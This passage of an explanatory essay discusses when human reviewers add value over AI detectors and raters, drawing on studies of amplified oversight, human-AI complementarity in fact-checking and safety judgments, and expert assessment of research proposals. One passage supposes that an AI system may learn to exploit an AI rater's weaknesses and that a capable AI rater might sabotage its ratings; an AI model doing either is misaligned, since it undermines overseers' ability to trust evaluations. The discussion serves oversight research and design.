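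Human reviewers can also hear appeals. A student can show an instructor earlier drafts, and a customer can explain why a recorded voice sounded strange. The Scottish councillor who reported a deepfake of herself needed someone at Meta to consider what she knew. Hearing an appeal is a different job from checking every flag, and it brings in evidence the detector never had. An organisation could let software make the first decision and have its reviewers hear appeals.

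Many decisions depend on more than whether an item is synthetic. A detector might correctly flag an obviously satirical video of a politician as synthetic, but someone still has to decide whether it would mislead viewers and whether the platform should label it, remove it or leave it alone. Experiments that score only "real" and "fake" don't measure this judgment.

Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. A provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This breaks the provider's promise, but the employer's overseer still has to decide whether the selection was unfair under EU discrimination law, which relies less on fixed statistical limits.

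These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify letting that person overrule a detector after a quick look at the same item. An organisation can have a person decide what to do about a fake, or hear appeals, without having them recheck every verdict.

### People who supervise other AI systems

AI developers face the same problem when they rely on people to judge their models' output. They use these judgments to help train models and test their safety, but the output is getting harder to judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term "amplified oversight" for using AI to help people supervise AI, including systems more capable than people.

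In one such study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid online workers checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater also checked each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning to a verdict. The rater's final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict.

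The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, the average person on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is synergy, because the combination did better than either people or the AI alone, but the gain was small because only about one sentence in seven went to people.

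Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. On sentences the AI had got wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect of this kind. Showing two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because people ignored such long texts.

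The best assistance showed people only the AI's search results and selected quotations, not its conclusions. When the AI's verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Combining the majority vote of people who saw the evidence with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

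Some of that last gain probably came from practice, since many of the people in that round had rated sentences before. In a later round, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time, and routing without any assistance reached 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may have slightly inflated the results.

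Later studies found less benefit from routing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone, on a set where people were right and the AI wrong for 8.9% of items. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They selected tasks that were difficult for models, which left more room for people to help. The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have reached 78.0%.

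None of the methods came close to that figure on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and other settings, and picked the best routing rule for each after seeing the test results. Even with that advantage, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single judge. The models' confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to show when a person should decide.

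Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often the majority of three people was right when the model's own separate answer was right and when it was wrong. The first column is derived from the study's other figures.

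| Kind of help | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| Smaller tasks from Gemini | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose by two points, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. If reviewers are there to catch what the model misses, this help made them less useful. People also became worse at judging detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, with accuracy falling from about 90% to 81% with one method and 85% with the other, although they did better on safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that the groups may have differed in other ways. When Gemini had already filled in the tasks, people often had little left to do except approve its answers. On questions about different cultures,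 for example, it had already answered 96% of the smaller tasks.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even as AI raters improve. An AI system may learn to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses, but fooling a person and an AI together may be harder. A capable AI rater might also sabotage its ratings. And people have knowledge of what they want that no model can entirely replace. Jain and colleagues also call complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14, but the Act never says that a person and an AI must be more accurate together than the AI alone.

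### Expert judgment of research proposals

People still do better than models at predicting which safety research proposals experts will favour. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by a language model. They selected 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance.

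The result depends on the test's design. Before any discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement reached 68%, but only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. It rose further when the analysis kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. So experts add something mainly when they feel sure after talking to a colleague, and a lab would probably learn much less from one expert's quick opinion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered view.

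Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, even when instructed not to. On pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

A larger limitation is that the correct answers are experts' preferences, so the test can't show whether the preferred research would have worked better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used results as the standard instead. In eight machine learning tasks, models and human experts chose experiments for the same coding agent to run. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score. In a separate Anthropic experiment on well-defined safety failures, AI agents did no better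 when they started from human researchers' ideas. Experts therefore still seem useful for questions that only other experts can settle, but they no longer outperform models on at least some questions that an experiment can answer.

### Designing review, and what it costs

To judge a reviewer's value, an organisation needs to test the reviewer, the detector and the two together on the same items, taken from the queue the reviewer will handle. The accuracy of the reviewer or the detector alone isn't enough. The main difficulty is finding enough items with known answers. Suppose a reviewer changes 15% of a detector's verdicts, 10% for the better and 5% for the worse. Detecting this five-point gain reliably would take about 470 items. At the rate Russell and colleagues paid their expert readers, having one person read that many articles would cost about $1,300. The organisation would also have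 to repeat the test as generators changed.

Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the detector's. The organisation can then measure how often each reviewer switches to a right verdict and how often to a wrong one, and can simulate the tie-break rule on its own cases. Recording judgments first doesn't stop reviewers from rejecting good advice, as happened in the experiment with deepfake videos. Regular unaided practice may also help preserve skills, which Berger and colleagues warn could decline when people lean on advice. This step adds little time if the reviewer would have examined the item anyway, but it removes most of the time saved if the detector was meant to speed up review.

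The records can also show which items people judge better than the detector. Those items should go to people, and the detector should decide the rest. If an organisation wants to help its reviewers, Jain and colleagues' results favour showing them evidence without the detector's verdict. Both choices need regular testing, because the assistance that at first helped the study's raters no longer helped once they had practised.

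Sending reviewers only the items a detector is unsure about also hides its confident mistakes from them, so they should check a random sample of the items it confidently cleared. The sample may have to be large. If one cleared item in 1,000 is fake, an organisation would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one fake, and the reviewer might still miss it.

Auditing overrides is a simple way to test whether reviewers are helping. When there are only two possible answers, overruling the detector improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. At the average rates in Berger and colleagues' data, about 43% would be right. If a person who is right 60% of the time reviews a 90% accurate detector, 17% would be. The auditor needs better evidence than the reviewer had, such as drafts or an original recording. The audit also has to sample verdicts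 that reviewers accepted, because an override log doesn't contain the errors they missed. Reviewers who know that only their overrides will be checked may also stop making them. If one kind of error is much worse than the other, the audit should count them separately.

Finally, the organisation should say what the reviewer is for, because each purpose needs a different arrangement. A reviewer who is there to improve accuracy should stay in the role only while tests show a gain. Someone who hears appeals needs time to gather new evidence and shouldn't have made the original decision. A person who takes responsibility for the outcome needs the authority to reject the detector's verdict or suspend use of the detector. One person may not be able to do all three jobs, so an honest description of the role may lead the organisation to hire more people or promise less.
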